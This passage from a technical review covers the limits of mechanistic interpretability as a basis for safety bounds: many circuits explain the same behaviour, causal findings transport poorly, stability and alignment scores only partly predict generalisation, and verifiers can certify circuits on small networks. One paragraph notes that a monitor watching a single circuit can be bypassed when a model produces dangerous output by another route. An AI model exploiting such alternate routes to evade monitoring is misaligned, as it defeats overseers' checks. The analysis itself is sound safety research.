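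According to Joshi and colleagues, counterfactual claims, the top rung of the causal ladder, require a structural model that specifies what stays fixed, and ordinary activation patching lacks one. The gap between the top two rungs is arguably narrower for a neural network than for a patient, because researchers can rerun the same prompt with the same weights and a single edit. More important for a bound, a counterfactual result about one prompt covers only that prompt. Whether an effect carries over to another population is a separate question, called transportability.

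Intervening on a mechanism also doesn't establish whether it is the only one. If researchers patch a set of components and the output changes, they have shown that the intervention is sufficient to shift behaviour on average over their prompts, but not that the behaviour needs those components. In the two-neuron network, each neuron is sufficient, so neither is necessary.

Joshi and colleagues audited claims in 50 interpretability papers, comparing the rung of each method with the rung that the wording suggested. They counted terms such as "encodes" and "the circuit" as top-rung language because these can imply a unique mechanism. Of 185 scored claims, 53.5% used wording above the method's rung, including 12.4% that were two rungs above it. Papers on circuit discovery had the highest average rate of overclaiming, at 64%.

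Language models classified the claims, and seven of them repeated the classification with moderate agreement. The share fell to 47% when the researchers stopped counting claims whose gap came only from conventional wording. For example, an author who writes "the circuit" may mean only the circuit that the paper found.

### Counting every explanation of a small network

In a very small network, researchers can count the alternative explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then looked for explanations using the two usual approaches in interpretability research.

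One way to explain a network's behaviour is to find a circuit and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that computed XOR with perfect accuracy. They then worked out which logic gates each neuron in a circuit could be computing, given its activations. Different combinations of gates can produce XOR. For example, "A or B, but not both" gives the same answers as "A without B, or B without A". On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations, for a total of 45,543.

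The other way is to start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues searched for neurons that matched the intermediate steps of two algorithms under interchange interventions. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

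These counts don't show that the circuits would make different predictions. Apart from some random noise, XOR has only four inputs, and every perfect circuit gives the right answer on all four. The 85 circuits reach those answers in different ways, so they could give different outputs for an untested input, such as 3, or after someone edits the network. Tests of language models leave out far more inputs.

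### Mappings flexible enough to fit anything

Alignment tests also depend on which mappings researchers allow between a network and an algorithm. Most studies allow only linear ones, such as rotations of the activation space. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) removed this restriction in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* and proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be aligned with any algorithm.

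A flexible enough mapping can act as a lookup table. If every input produces different activations, the mapping can identify the input from them and compute the algorithm's intermediate variable. When a researcher swaps that variable, the mapping can produce activations that lead to the output the algorithm predicts. The mapping then does the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. Sutter and colleagues reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the indirect object task with randomly initialised language models, which cannot do the task.

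A lookup table fitted to source inputs has no reliable entries for new ones, so a perfect score from such a table gives no reason to expect a match on Q. Allowing only linear mappings avoids the problem but assumes the network stores its variables linearly.

### Circuits with little in common

Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, so researchers search for alternatives to the ones they find. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found a circuit in GPT-2 and then searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. They required each circuit to work on its own, with every other edge set to zero. For the indirect object task, the two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both chose the right name every time, but they shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges that appear in at least one of them. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 46. Across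 nine tasks, the overlap ranged from 4.1% to 11%.

Chen and colleagues then repeated the search 20 times, and only 11 edges appeared in every circuit for the indirect object task. They take this as evidence against a common core, but those 11 edges alone produced the right name over 90% of the time, and three of them produced it 86.7% of the time. When the researchers excluded these three edges from the search, they could not find a circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the whole task. They found good circuits without the three edges after splitting the sentences by the order of the names. Whether a component seems indispensable can therefore depend on the choice of P.

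The three edges form a single path from the input, through the first MLP block and one late attention head, to the output. Wang and colleagues appear to have identified the same head as one that makes the right name less likely in the full model. If so, the tiny circuit uses the head differently from the full model. A circuit that succeeds in isolation may not reflect what the model normally does.

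Stricter tests leave fewer alternative circuits. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues searched for circuits with a method called Edge Pruning. When circuits only had to give the right name, the least similar pair shared about 6% of their edges. The lowest overlap rose to 34% when circuits had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word.

### What the existence proof assumes

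Chen and colleagues also prove a theorem about circuits with low overlap. It makes four assumptions:

- Components add their outputs to the residual stream, and the proof leaves out the normalisation steps of real models.
- On the task's inputs, each edge in a circuit makes an approximately fixed contribution to the logits, and these contributions add up.
- The model's top answer leads every other answer by at least γ on every task input, and running a circuit alone changes each logit by less than γ/2.
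- Two sets of edges with little overlap make nearly equal total contributions.

Both circuits therefore give the same top answer as the model on every task input, because the leading logit can fall by less than γ/2 and a rival can rise by less than γ/2, which is too little to change their order. This follows directly from the third assumption, which requires the circuits to stay close to the model. The fourth assumption shows only that the two circuits are close to each other.

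Chen and colleagues support the fourth assumption with a counting argument. If there are more possible circuits than distinguishable patterns of output, two circuits must produce nearly the same pattern. But the number of patterns grows exponentially with the number of test prompts. The proof treats each attention head and MLP block as one component. GPT-2 small has 156 of these, so about 6 × 10^45 circuits keep exactly half of them. Suppose each component can change a prompt's score by as much as the difference we are willing to ignore. The argument then guarantees a matching pair on 20 prompts but not on 21, even if the two circuits are allowed to share most of their components. Dividing the model into finer parts raises this limit but doesn't remove it. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence than the theorem that real models contain circuits with little overlap and nearly the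 same output, and neither covers inputs outside the task.

### Are the different circuits interchangeable?

Makou and colleagues kept the search method fixed and varied the words in the prompts. In their copying task, the model receives a sequence such as A B C D, some unrelated words, and then A B C again, and should continue with D. They drew the words from four groups, ranging from less to more common in the training data, plus a mixed control group. This gave them 75 circuits from five Pythia models.

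The circuits differed between word groups, but they differed almost as much between repeated searches on the same group. In the largest model, Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three searches on the same group. Edges that appeared for only one group kept 81% to 97% of their accuracy gain when used on the others. In the four larger models, edges found for at least three of the five groups accounted for nearly all of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues conclude that the circuits carry out the same computation. As a check, they trained small networks to switch between two different rules, and the same tests detected the difference.

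Even so, the circuits did not all transfer equally well. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found on rarer words scored 92.1% on common ones, but circuits found on common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. The full model got at least 92.9% right in every group. A circuit found on common words would therefore be a poor basis for a bound that covers rarer words, even if the model handles common and rarer words the same way.

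Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied the method instead. The EU's AI Act requires technical documentation for high-risk systems, and Mahale asked whether two competent analysts would file compatible accounts of the same model. The study searched for circuits for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, combining different published choices of search objective, ablation method, metric and other settings. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit, and the median pair of circuits shared 4% of its edges. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement about where the behaviour occurs and how many components it involves, and these statements differed for 73% of pairs. When Mahale removed size from the statements and compared only circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs still differed on which layers were mainly responsible.

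Mahale also checked whether circuits got the same examples right. Pairs agreed 60% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.015. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable, contrary to what Makou and colleagues found.

The conflict is smaller than it looks. Makou and colleagues report that in the four larger models, pairs of circuits were either both right or both wrong on 78% to 93% of examples. But two circuits that are each right 92% of the time, with unrelated errors, would agree this way on 0.92² + 0.08² = 85% of examples. At their study's accuracies of about 88% to 96%, chance agreement is roughly 79% to 92%. Their agreement rates are therefore compatible with circuits that fail on different examples, as Mahale's do.

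A third of Mahale's circuits had only ten edges, and accuracy ranged from about 51% for small circuits to 95% for large ones. Many of the circuits barely performed the task, so their disagreement is weak evidence about how many mechanisms the model has. The two studies also used different models and tasks. Both sets of results are consistent with a model having one broadly shared computation, with each search extracting an imperfect version that has its own errors. Those errors matter for a bound because the first premise limits the mismatch on each input.

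### Why searches give unstable results

Some of this variation comes from the way searches rank components. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) treats circuit discovery as an estimation problem. Activation patching gives a component's exact effect for one prompt and one corrupted version of that prompt. The search then averages these effects over a sample of prompts and keeps the components or edges that score highly.

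The three researchers studied three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They resampled the prompts 100 times, paraphrased them, and varied the corruption and the search settings. The exact effects varied widely from prompt to prompt, even within one distribution. Fast approximations added more noise, and the final selection could turn small changes in scores into large changes in the circuit. The researchers recommend routinely resampling the data and reporting how much the circuit changes.

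Resampling measures the uncertainty from having a limited sample of P. A larger sample reduces that uncertainty, but a search could return the same circuit from every large sample of P and still leave out the component that matters most on Q. Suppose one component changes the output by 5 on 1% of prompts in P and by nothing on the rest, while another changes it by 0.1 on every prompt. Their average effects on P are 0.05 and 0.1, so a search with a cutoff of 0.08 keeps only the second. If prompts that the first component affects in this way make up 20% of Q, its average effect there is 1, ten times that of the second.

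Agreeing on a standard method would help only partly. In Mahale's study, holding the evaluation metric constant reduced disagreement between statements more than holding any other setting constant, but 59% of pairs still differed. Holding the random choice of prompts constant made almost no difference.

### Does a bound need a unique circuit?

The first premise of the argument for a bound requires only that some circuit stays within δ of the model throughout Z. If researchers can prove this for one circuit, they can ignore the others. In the silent-neuron network, the smaller circuit was enough for a valid bound, and the larger one would have worked too. Having several candidates can even help, because researchers can use whichever is easiest to analyse.

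In their work on small networks, Méloux and colleagues discuss a similar view, that an explanation need not be unique if it predicts behaviour or helps people control it. They point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions. The comparison works for circuits only if the circuits also agree on the inputs of interest. Evidence from samples of P doesn't show which candidate circuits will keep matching the model on Q. Joshi and colleagues make this point against judging interpretability purely by practical success, since success on a test task supports wider conclusions only if it rules out explanations that would work on the test and fail elsewhere.

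Choosing among many circuits also weakens the statistics on P itself. The limit of about 0.1% from 3,000 clean tests applies only to a circuit chosen in advance. Mahale's study produced 3,218 distinct circuits. If researchers used the same 3,000 tests to choose one of them, a circuit might pass by luck. Allowing for this raises the limit to about 0.37%. Researchers can restore the 0.1% limit by testing the chosen circuit on 3,000 fresh inputs.

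Comparing circuits can reveal errors but cannot rule them out. If two circuits differ by more than 2δ on some input, at least one of them is more than δ from the model on that input. But even if they agree, both may have left out the same silent neuron.

Uniqueness matters more when engineers want to prevent a behaviour. Suppose they find a circuit that produces dangerous instructions and switch it off. A proof that this circuit reproduces the behaviour puts no limit on what the rest of the model can do without it. In the two-neuron network, removing either neuron leaves every answer unchanged, and in GPT-2 the backup name movers take over when the main ones fail. To bound the behaviour, engineers would have to show that no other route can produce it, or prove directly that the edited model meets the requirement. A monitor that watches only one circuit has the same limitation, because the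 model could produce the dangerous output by another route.

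## Assumptions under which a causal finding carries over

Suppose researchers have settled on one circuit, measured how much ablating it changes the model's output on P, and now want to know the effect on Q. Doctors face the same problem when they run a trial in one population and want to treat another. Researchers in causal inference have worked out which assumptions make it valid to carry a result from one setting to the other.

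### Transporting an effect to a new population

Pearl and Bareinboim (2015), in *External Validity*, define transportability as a licence to apply a causal effect found by experiment in one population to another population where researchers can only observe.

Suppose a trial in one city finds that a drug raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points among young patients and 30 points among old ones. Half the patients are young, so the average effect is 20 points. In a second city 80% of patients are young. If age is the only relevant difference between the cities, the average effect there is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 14 points, and nobody needs to run a second trial. In general,

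effect in the new population = sum over groups of (effect in the group) × (group's share of the new population).

Now suppose the second city's water contains a mineral that may block the drug, and nobody there has taken the drug yet. The drug might work as well as in the first city or not at all, and the available data would be the same either way. Reweighting by age doesn't help because the effect within each age group may differ between the cities.

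To tell such cases apart, researchers draw a selection diagram, which is a causal diagram with extra arrows wherever the two populations may differ. In *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013), the extra arrows represent unobserved factors that could cause the differences. The extra arrow points to age in the first example and to recovery in the second. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) formally defines an effect as transportable if the diagram, the experiments and the observations from both populations leave only one possible value for it.

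A graphical procedure can settle this before anyone collects data, and it produces a formula whenever one exists. But the result depends on the diagram being correct. If researchers don't know about the mineral and leave out its arrow, the procedure will produce a formula that reweights by age, which will give the wrong answer.

Reweighting by the wrong variable can also create an error where there was none. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* includes a diagram of two populations with the same age distribution but a different link between age and some recorded marker. Suppose doctors in our two cities record grey hair instead of age. Half the patients in each city are old, but half the old patients in the second city dye their hair. Only 25% of patients there look grey, so reweighting by hair colour predicts an effect of 0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × 10 = 15 points, when the true effect is still 20.

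### Invariance across environments

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, observe that a causal model's predictions generally still hold when the environment changes, while a non-causal model's predictions can be very wrong. For example, infections cause fevers, and fevers lead people to buy painkillers. In one town, either infections or painkiller sales can predict how many people have a fever. If the next town gives painkillers away, sales no longer predict fevers there, but infections still do.

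Peters and colleagues look for causes by collecting data from several settings and keeping every model whose predictions are equally accurate in all of them. With high probability the true causal model is among those they keep, which gives valid confidence intervals for the causal effects.

Passing this test doesn't guarantee that a model will work in the next setting. If no town in the data gives painkillers away, the model based on sales passes too. Even the causal model can fail if something in the new town, such as a vaccine, changes how often infections lead to fever.

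### What stays fixed in a neural network

A trained network's weights are the same for every input, so if only the input distribution changes, from P to Q, the extra arrows in a selection diagram can point only to the inputs. Ablating a component has the same effect on a given prompt whichever distribution the prompt came from. Invariance therefore holds trivially for the network as a whole, whereas medical researchers cannot assume it for the human body.

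The transport formula also holds if we treat each prompt as its own group, but it then requires the effect on every prompt that Q can produce. If we could measure all of those effects, we would not need the formula. It saves work only when the number of groups is manageable and the average effect within each group is the same wherever the prompts come from.

A simplified causal model of the network suggests what those groups should be, but factors the model leaves out can also affect the result. For instance, the account of the indirect object circuit covers names but not the object being given. In uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's tests, the worst mismatches between the circuit and the full network often involved a kiss or a necklace. If Q contains more romantic sentences than P, groups based only on the pattern of names will give the wrong average.

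In the silent-neuron network, the rule "output equals input" would pass an invariance test that used the input ranges [0, 0.5] and [0.5, 1] as environments, but it fails for inputs above 1. To someone who believes the rule, the mechanism would seem to change there, even though the network stays the same.

The open question is whether the same simplified causal model still describes the network on new inputs. In their definition of causal abstraction, Geiger and colleagues allow the mapping from network to algorithm to be partial, meaning that it may assign values to the algorithm's variables for only some of the network's possible states. Their standard form of abstraction also covers only interventions that use values the network takes on its stated inputs. A new input can produce activations to which the mapping assigns no values. They also worry that a causal variable may exist only on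 the inputs used to find it, especially with more powerful search methods, which can overfit more easily.

A small hand-built network, adapted from one of theirs, illustrates how an exact description can stop being true. The task is to say whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that both pairs match or both pairs don't. Each object has a number. Let a be the gap between the two numbers in the first pair, and b the gap in the second. The network computes

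Y = |a − b| − 0.99 × (a + b)

and answers "alike" if Y is zero or less. If both pairs match, Y is 0. If only one pair matches, Y is 0.01 times the other pair's gap, which is positive, so the answer is "not alike". If neither pair matches and the gaps are equal, Y is negative and the answer is "alike" again.

Suppose a researcher numbers the objects from 0 to 199 and tests every combination. The network makes no mistakes and passes every interchange intervention for the obvious algorithm, which checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. Now suppose someone adds an object numbered 200. For the pairs (0, 200) and (0, 1), Y is 199 − 0.99 × 201 = 0.01, and the network answers "not alike" even though neither pair matches. The network's answer now also depends on the size of each pair's gap, whereas on the old inputs it depended only on whether each pair matched.

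According to the formula, the simplified description holds exactly when neither gap is more than 199 times the other, leaving aside gaps of zero. A researcher can derive this limit from the weights but not from tests on objects numbered 0 to 199, because all of those tests succeed.

Geiger and colleagues expect a description to carry over more reliably if its variables correspond to quantities the network uses to process many kinds of input. They see this as a partial reason to prefer linear mappings. Their expectation is a sensible guide for choosing among descriptions, but it doesn't establish how far any of them carries over.

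Joshi and colleagues apply the idea of transportability to model edits, which are changes researchers make to a model to alter, for example, a fact it states. Some edits stop working when a user paraphrases the question. Joshi and colleagues attribute such failures to unexamined assumptions about transport. One research question they leave open is whether researchers could use formal criteria to predict, before making an edit, which prompts it will carry over to.

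### Circuit stability

If a finding carries over only when a simplified description stays the same, one approach is to measure how much that description changes. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, does this across the parts of a single task. Sun gives each edge a number, the average change in the model's performance when researchers ablate that edge, rather than sorting edges into those inside and outside a circuit. The full list of numbers is a soft circuit.

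Sun then divides the task into subtasks, finds a soft circuit for each, and compares them by Spearman's rank correlation. This is 1 if two lists put the edges in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. A model is ε-circuit stable if, for every division of the task under consideration,

average correlation between the soft circuits of two randomly drawn subtasks > ε.

The draws follow the task's own distribution, so common subtasks count for more. Two soft circuits are α-equivalent if their correlation is at least α.

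In the first case study, the language model Gemma-2-2b added two numbers of one to eight digits each, which gives 64 subtasks. With α set to 0.6, the soft circuits fell into about five families. Sums with the longer number first were in a different family from sums with the longer number second. The order doesn't affect the answer, but swapping the lengths sometimes changed the model's accuracy by more than 20%. With α at 0.4, all 64 subtasks formed a single family, so the model seems to use some of the same components for all of them.

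The second case study used the model phi-1.5 and logical expressions such as "not (True)". If "not" is the only operator, adding parentheses never changes the answer, but the model used measurably different soft circuits with and without them, and its performance dropped by 40% when Sun added them. In expressions that also contain "and", parentheses can change the answer. The soft circuits differed here too, but performance stayed steady. Sun treats the difference in circuits as a fault in the first case and as appropriate in the second. So to interpret a stability score, someone must already know which inputs call for the same computation. This is easy for logic and addition but much harder for a chatbot in an unfamiliar environment.

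A third study found that two larger models had more stable soft circuits when they wrote out their reasoning before judging statements about sports. The subtasks were random fifths of the dataset, so, as Sun points out, this measures how much the soft circuit varies between samples rather than its stability across real subtasks.

These results link stability to accuracy on a few tasks. A more basic drawback for a safety bound is that the definition gives little weight to rare subtasks. Suppose a model uses one soft circuit on 99% of a task and an unrelated one on the remaining 1%. Two random draws use different circuits only about 2% of the time, so the average correlation is still 0.98. Sun intends this, arguing that the skills needed for improbable subtasks are unimportant. In safety work, a rare subtask may be the one that matters most. The subtasks also all come from one source distribution,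 so the score doesn't cover inputs outside it.

### The Circuit Alignment Score

Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) consider more than one source in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (OOD stands for out of distribution). They use image classifiers and datasets with several kinds of picture, called domains. The dataset PACS, for example, has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven classes of object, including dogs and guitars.

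For each class and domain they find a circuit by switching off individual units and measuring how much the score for the right class falls. They keep the units with the largest effects, 30 per layer on PACS, and connect those that influence one another. A similarity function then compares any two circuits on a scale from 0 to 1, based on the shape of their graphs. Let S_ij be the similarity between the circuit for class i in one domain and the circuit for class j in another. With c classes, the Circuit Alignment Score (CAS) is

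CAS = (1/c) × Σ S_ii − (1/(c(c − 1))) × Σ S_ij, where the second sum covers all pairs with i ≠ j.

The first term is high if a photograph and a cartoon of a dog activate the same circuit, and the second is high if the circuits for dogs and guitars are similar. If same-class similarities average 0.75 and cross-class similarities average 0.25, the score is 0.5.

Banerjee and colleagues trained 48 classifiers, one for each combination of four architectures, four training methods and three settings for regularisation, which discourages overfitting. They trained each classifier on all but one of the domains and tested it on the one left out. They then checked how well several measures ranked the classifiers by accuracy on that domain. The best measure based on activations was CKA, which compares the patterns of activation that different inputs produce.

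| Rank correlation with accuracy on the unseen domain | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Alignment Score | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy on fresh images from the training domains | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| CKA | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

If scores and accuracies roughly follow a joint bell curve, a correlation of 0.88 means that the score ranks about 85% of pairs of classifiers correctly. A correlation of 0.58 means it ranks about 70% correctly, and guessing would give 50%.

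Circuits also changed with the domain, although each network's weights stayed fixed. The average score was 0.62 between photographs and paintings but only 0.28 between photographs and sketches. Instability in the circuit search explains only a small part of this change. On PACS, circuits from two samples of the same domain differed by about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, while circuits from different domains differed by about 0.50.

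Some of the correlation may come from the choice of classifiers. Three of the four training methods push a model to treat the training domains alike, and the classifiers clustered by method, with ordinary training lowest on both score and accuracy. However, the score also ranked architectures well when Banerjee and colleagues held the training method fixed. The correlation also depends on how many units are kept. On PACS, it peaks at the default of 30 and falls to 0.71 with 5. Choosing the default by this peak would require the accuracies that the score is meant to predict. Banerjee and colleagues give a separate reason for keeping about 30 units, which is that adding more barely improves a circuit's own accuracy.

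### Circuits for a domain without data

Banerjee and colleagues define the score for a new domain by comparing a model's circuits there with its circuits in the training domains. Finding the new circuits would require images from the new domain, but the method is meant for cases where none are available. In the experiments they therefore compare the training domains with each other. To predict accuracy on sketches, they measure how similar a classifier's circuits are across photographs, paintings and cartoons. Finding these circuits takes labelled images from every training domain, although they describe the prediction as coming from the weights alone.

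The prediction assumes that a model whose circuits agree across the known domains will also perform well in a new one. With only one training domain, circuits could only be compared with themselves, and the correlation on the three datasets was between about 0.39 and 0.52.

### What the theorems establish

Banerjee and colleagues prove that if a classifier is perfectly accurate on essentially every domain, its circuits for each class share a common part across domains and remain distinct from the circuits for other classes. The converse, which anyone using the score needs, is false in general. Preserved circuits do not guarantee accuracy, because a model can use the same circuit in every domain and misclassify the same unusual images in each. Circuits based on average effects can also miss a component that matters for only a few images.

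Banerjee and colleagues' result has gaps even in the direction they prove. It requires every two domains to share some possible images of each class, but they measured almost no overlap between photographs and sketches. They also argue that same-class similarity is above some positive number and cross-class similarity is below some number less than 1, then assume without proof that the first number is larger. This assumption could fail, because circuits for dogs and horses might share more components than circuits for dogs in photographs and dogs in sketches.

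Inferring accuracy from score depends on monotonicity, the assumption that a model more accurate than another across all domains also has a higher average score. If this holds, ranking models by score also ranks them by accuracy. Banerjee and colleagues don't prove the assumption, but they test it on their classifiers and conclude that it holds approximately, with most exceptions among models of similar accuracy. On DomainNet's quick drawings, however, models from one training method had similar scores but differed in accuracy by up to 15 percentage points.

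A further theorem concerns the number of domains. Let m be the difference between two models' true average scores, and σ the standard deviation of that difference from one domain to another. If the M domains are independent draws from one distribution, then

probability that the sample ranks the two models in the wrong order ≤ σ² / (M × m²).

PACS provides three training domains at a time. If σ equals m, the limit is one in three, and reducing it to 5% would take 20 domains. The dataset's creators also chose its domains (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches) deliberately, so it is unclear what distribution they could be independent draws from.

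Even if all these assumptions held exactly, the result would only be a ranking, and the best of the 48 models could still be unsafe. On PACS, the configuration with the highest score reached 89.4% accuracy, so it misclassified more than one image in ten. Banerjee and colleagues report that accuracies predicted from the score were off by 2.14 percentage points on average, but an average error doesn't limit the error for any particular model. They recommend the score as an aid to choosing models, alongside ordinary validation, and the evidence supports that use.

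### A bound from independently drawn environments

If environments are independent draws from one distribution, engineers can bound a model's chance of failure in a new draw without identifying any circuits. If they test the model in 60 such environments and it fails in none, they can say with 95% confidence that its chance of failing in the next one is at most 5%. The calculation is the same as for 3,000 clean tests on P, with environments in place of prompts. Engineers can define failure however they like, for example as breaking a requirement on more than 1% of prompts, as long as they do so in advance and can tell whether it occurred.

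With three environments, the most that PACS offers for training, the same calculation gives a limit of 63%, and with DomainNet's five it gives 45%. A limit of 1% requires about 300 environments. Running more prompts in each environment doesn't replace drawing more environments, because sixty thousand prompts from a single hospital are still one draw from the distribution of hospitals.

The bound assumes that the environments studied are a random sample, which can be a hard condition to meet. If engineers choose 60 hospitals at random from a national register, the bound applies to another hospital chosen from that register in the same way. It doesn't apply to a hospital abroad, or to the same hospitals after they all buy a new scanner. If the engineers pick 60 hospitals that were willing to take part, the sample isn't random, so the assumption fails.

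Circuit knowledge would improve on this bound only if it reduced the number of environments engineers need to test or justified a conclusion about environments outside the distribution they sampled. The transport formula suggests how. Suppose researchers could sort every possible prompt into four kinds and prove that each kind has the same failure rate in every environment of interest. Engineers could then run 3,000 random tests on each kind. If the model passed them all, each kind's failure rate would be at most about 0.15%, with 95% confidence that all four limits hold. Any new environment is a mixture of the four kinds, so its failure rate would also be at most about 0.15%, whatever the proportions and even if it came from a different distribution than earlier environments.

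Almost all the difficulty lies in proving that the four rates stay the same. Researchers would have to show that no other feature of a prompt affects them, including features that never appear in P. If attackers can choose individual prompts, the proof has to cover every prompt of each kind, not just the average rate. Experiments on P can suggest how to sort the prompts, but researchers have to derive the proof from the weights.

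## Certifying circuits over a stated set of inputs

Programs called neural network verifiers can prove facts about a network's behaviour from its weights, at least when the network is small. Given a region of inputs and a description of the unsafe outputs, a verifier tries to prove that no input in the region produces an unsafe output. If it finds an input that does, it returns that input as a counterexample. If it runs out of time, the claim is neither proved nor disproved.

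The region is often a small neighbourhood of one image. For example, it might contain every image made by slightly lightening or darkening each pixel in a picture of a handwritten 7 that a classifier recognises, with any answer other than "7" counted as unsafe. A single proof can cover all the images in this region, whereas testing can't because there are infinitely many.

### How a verifier works

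The simplest method passes ranges of values through the network instead of single values. Suppose a network with two neurons computes

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x),

which is the absolute value of x. The requirement is that y never exceeds 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2, which is too weak to prove the requirement. The estimate is too high because the two neurons are never active at the same time.

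The verifier can fix this by splitting the region at 0. When x is positive the second neuron is off, so y is at most 1. When x is negative the first neuron is off, and y is again at most 1. The two halves cover the whole region, so the requirement holds.

This method is called branch and bound. The number of cases can double with each neuron, so modern verifiers first try to compute ranges tight enough to make splitting unnecessary. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN won the field's annual contest. This tool bounds each neuron's response between straight lines, carries these bounds through the network, and splits only where the resulting range is still too loose.

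Many verifiers prove results for exact real arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a result very close to the limit can depend on how a particular machine does its calculations. Verifiers can also contain bugs, so the contest includes problems with known answers and deducts 150 points for a wrong result, compared with the 10 it awards for a right one.

### Circuits that match the model throughout a region

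Hadad and colleagues use α,β-CROWN to certify their input-robust circuits, whose outputs stay within δ of the model's throughout a region of inputs. They give the verifier a combined network in which the model and the circuit receive the same input, and a result counts as unsafe if their outputs differ by more than δ.

This test fixes the values of the ablated components, which is a weakness because a circuit might match the model when those values are zero but not when they are something else. Hadad and colleagues define a second property, patching robustness, in which the circuit runs on a known input x while the ablated components can take any values they would have on another input z from a region. For certification, the combined network runs the full model on z and copies the ablated components' activations into the circuit, which runs on x. The verifier then checks every z in the region.

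Patching robustness alone doesn't cover new inputs, because the circuit's own input stays fixed. A larger construction with three copies certifies robustness to patching and to input changes together, by letting the input vary over one region while the ablated components take values from another.

### Removing components one at a time

The search for a certified circuit starts with the full network and goes through its components from the last layer to the first. It removes a component only if the verifier can prove that the circuit would still match the full network without it.

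This procedure can get stuck. One of Hadad and colleagues' examples is a network that computes

ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x

for x between 0 and 1. The first two terms cancel, so the output is x. Setting the first or third term to zero gives 0, and setting the second to zero gives 2x. The search therefore keeps all three terms, although the third would be enough on its own.

Adding a component to a good circuit can make it worse. The third term alone matches the model, but adding the first changes the output to 2x. A test of faithfulness is monotonic if adding components never makes a passing circuit fail.

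With a monotonic test, one pass of the search finds a circuit that contains no smaller passing circuit. Suppose the final circuit contained a smaller one that passes, and pick a component that only the larger circuit has. When the search tested removing that component, everything in the smaller circuit was still present. By monotonicity, the circuit would have passed without the component, so the search would have removed it.

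Hadad and colleagues prove that the test is monotonic if it requires both kinds of robustness together and meets two further conditions. The region that supplies the replacement values must include the input region. It must also contain, for any mixture of activations from different inputs, a single input that produces that mixture. The smaller circuit has then already passed with every possible combination of values in the missing components, and adding a component back only selects some of those combinations, so the larger circuit passes too.

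The condition on mixtures is strict, and the three-term network fails it. Its first two terms are always equal, so no input makes one of them 0.2 and the other 0.7. If both take their values from another input z, they cancel, and the third term alone still passes as a circuit. But if the first term is added back to the circuit while the second still takes its value from z, the output is 2x − z, which is wrong whenever z differs from x. Neurons in real networks also tend to vary together, so few are likely to meet the condition exactly.

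A passing circuit may not be the smallest overall, even if it contains no smaller passing circuit. Hadad and colleagues look for the smallest by finding blocking sets, which are groups of components whose joint removal from the full network breaks the match. If the test is monotonic, every passing circuit must include at least one member of each blocking set, and the smallest set of components that meets this requirement is the smallest circuit. On MNIST images, they searched for blocking sets of up to three neurons, which gave a lower limit on circuit size. Some circuits from the one-pass search reached that limit.

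A safety bound doesn't require the smallest circuit, although a smaller one may be easier to analyse.

### Experiments on small image networks

Hadad and colleagues tested four networks with between 8 and 72 components each. Three were classifiers, one each for handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The fourth, TaxiNet, predicts a control value for a taxiing aircraft from an image of the runway. The components were neurons in the MNIST network and convolutional filters in the other three. Each filter detects a pattern across the image.

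The ordinary search and the certified search each found circuits from batches of three images. The ordinary search checked only that a circuit matched the model on those images, whereas the certified search proved that the match held throughout a neighbourhood of each image. Both used zero ablation. A verifier then checked whether the ordinary search's circuits also matched the model throughout the neighbourhoods.

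| Network | Largest pixel change | Ordinary circuits that match throughout | Average size, ordinary / certified | Average time, ordinary / certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 46.5% | 16.5 / 19.2 | 0.23 s / 50 min |
| MNIST | 0.01 | 19.2% | 12.6 / 15.8 | 0.31 s / 10 min |
| GTSRB | 0.001 | 27.6% | 28.9 / 29.6 | 0.11 s / 17 min |
| TaxiNet | 0.005 | 9.5% | 5.8 / 6.8 | 0.01 s / 3 min |

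All the certified circuits matched throughout, which was guaranteed because the search removes a component only after proving that the circuit will still match without it. The certified circuits needed only a few more components than the ordinary ones, which is the more informative result. The figures exclude the 1% to 5% of cases in which the verifier timed out before determining whether the ordinary circuit matched.

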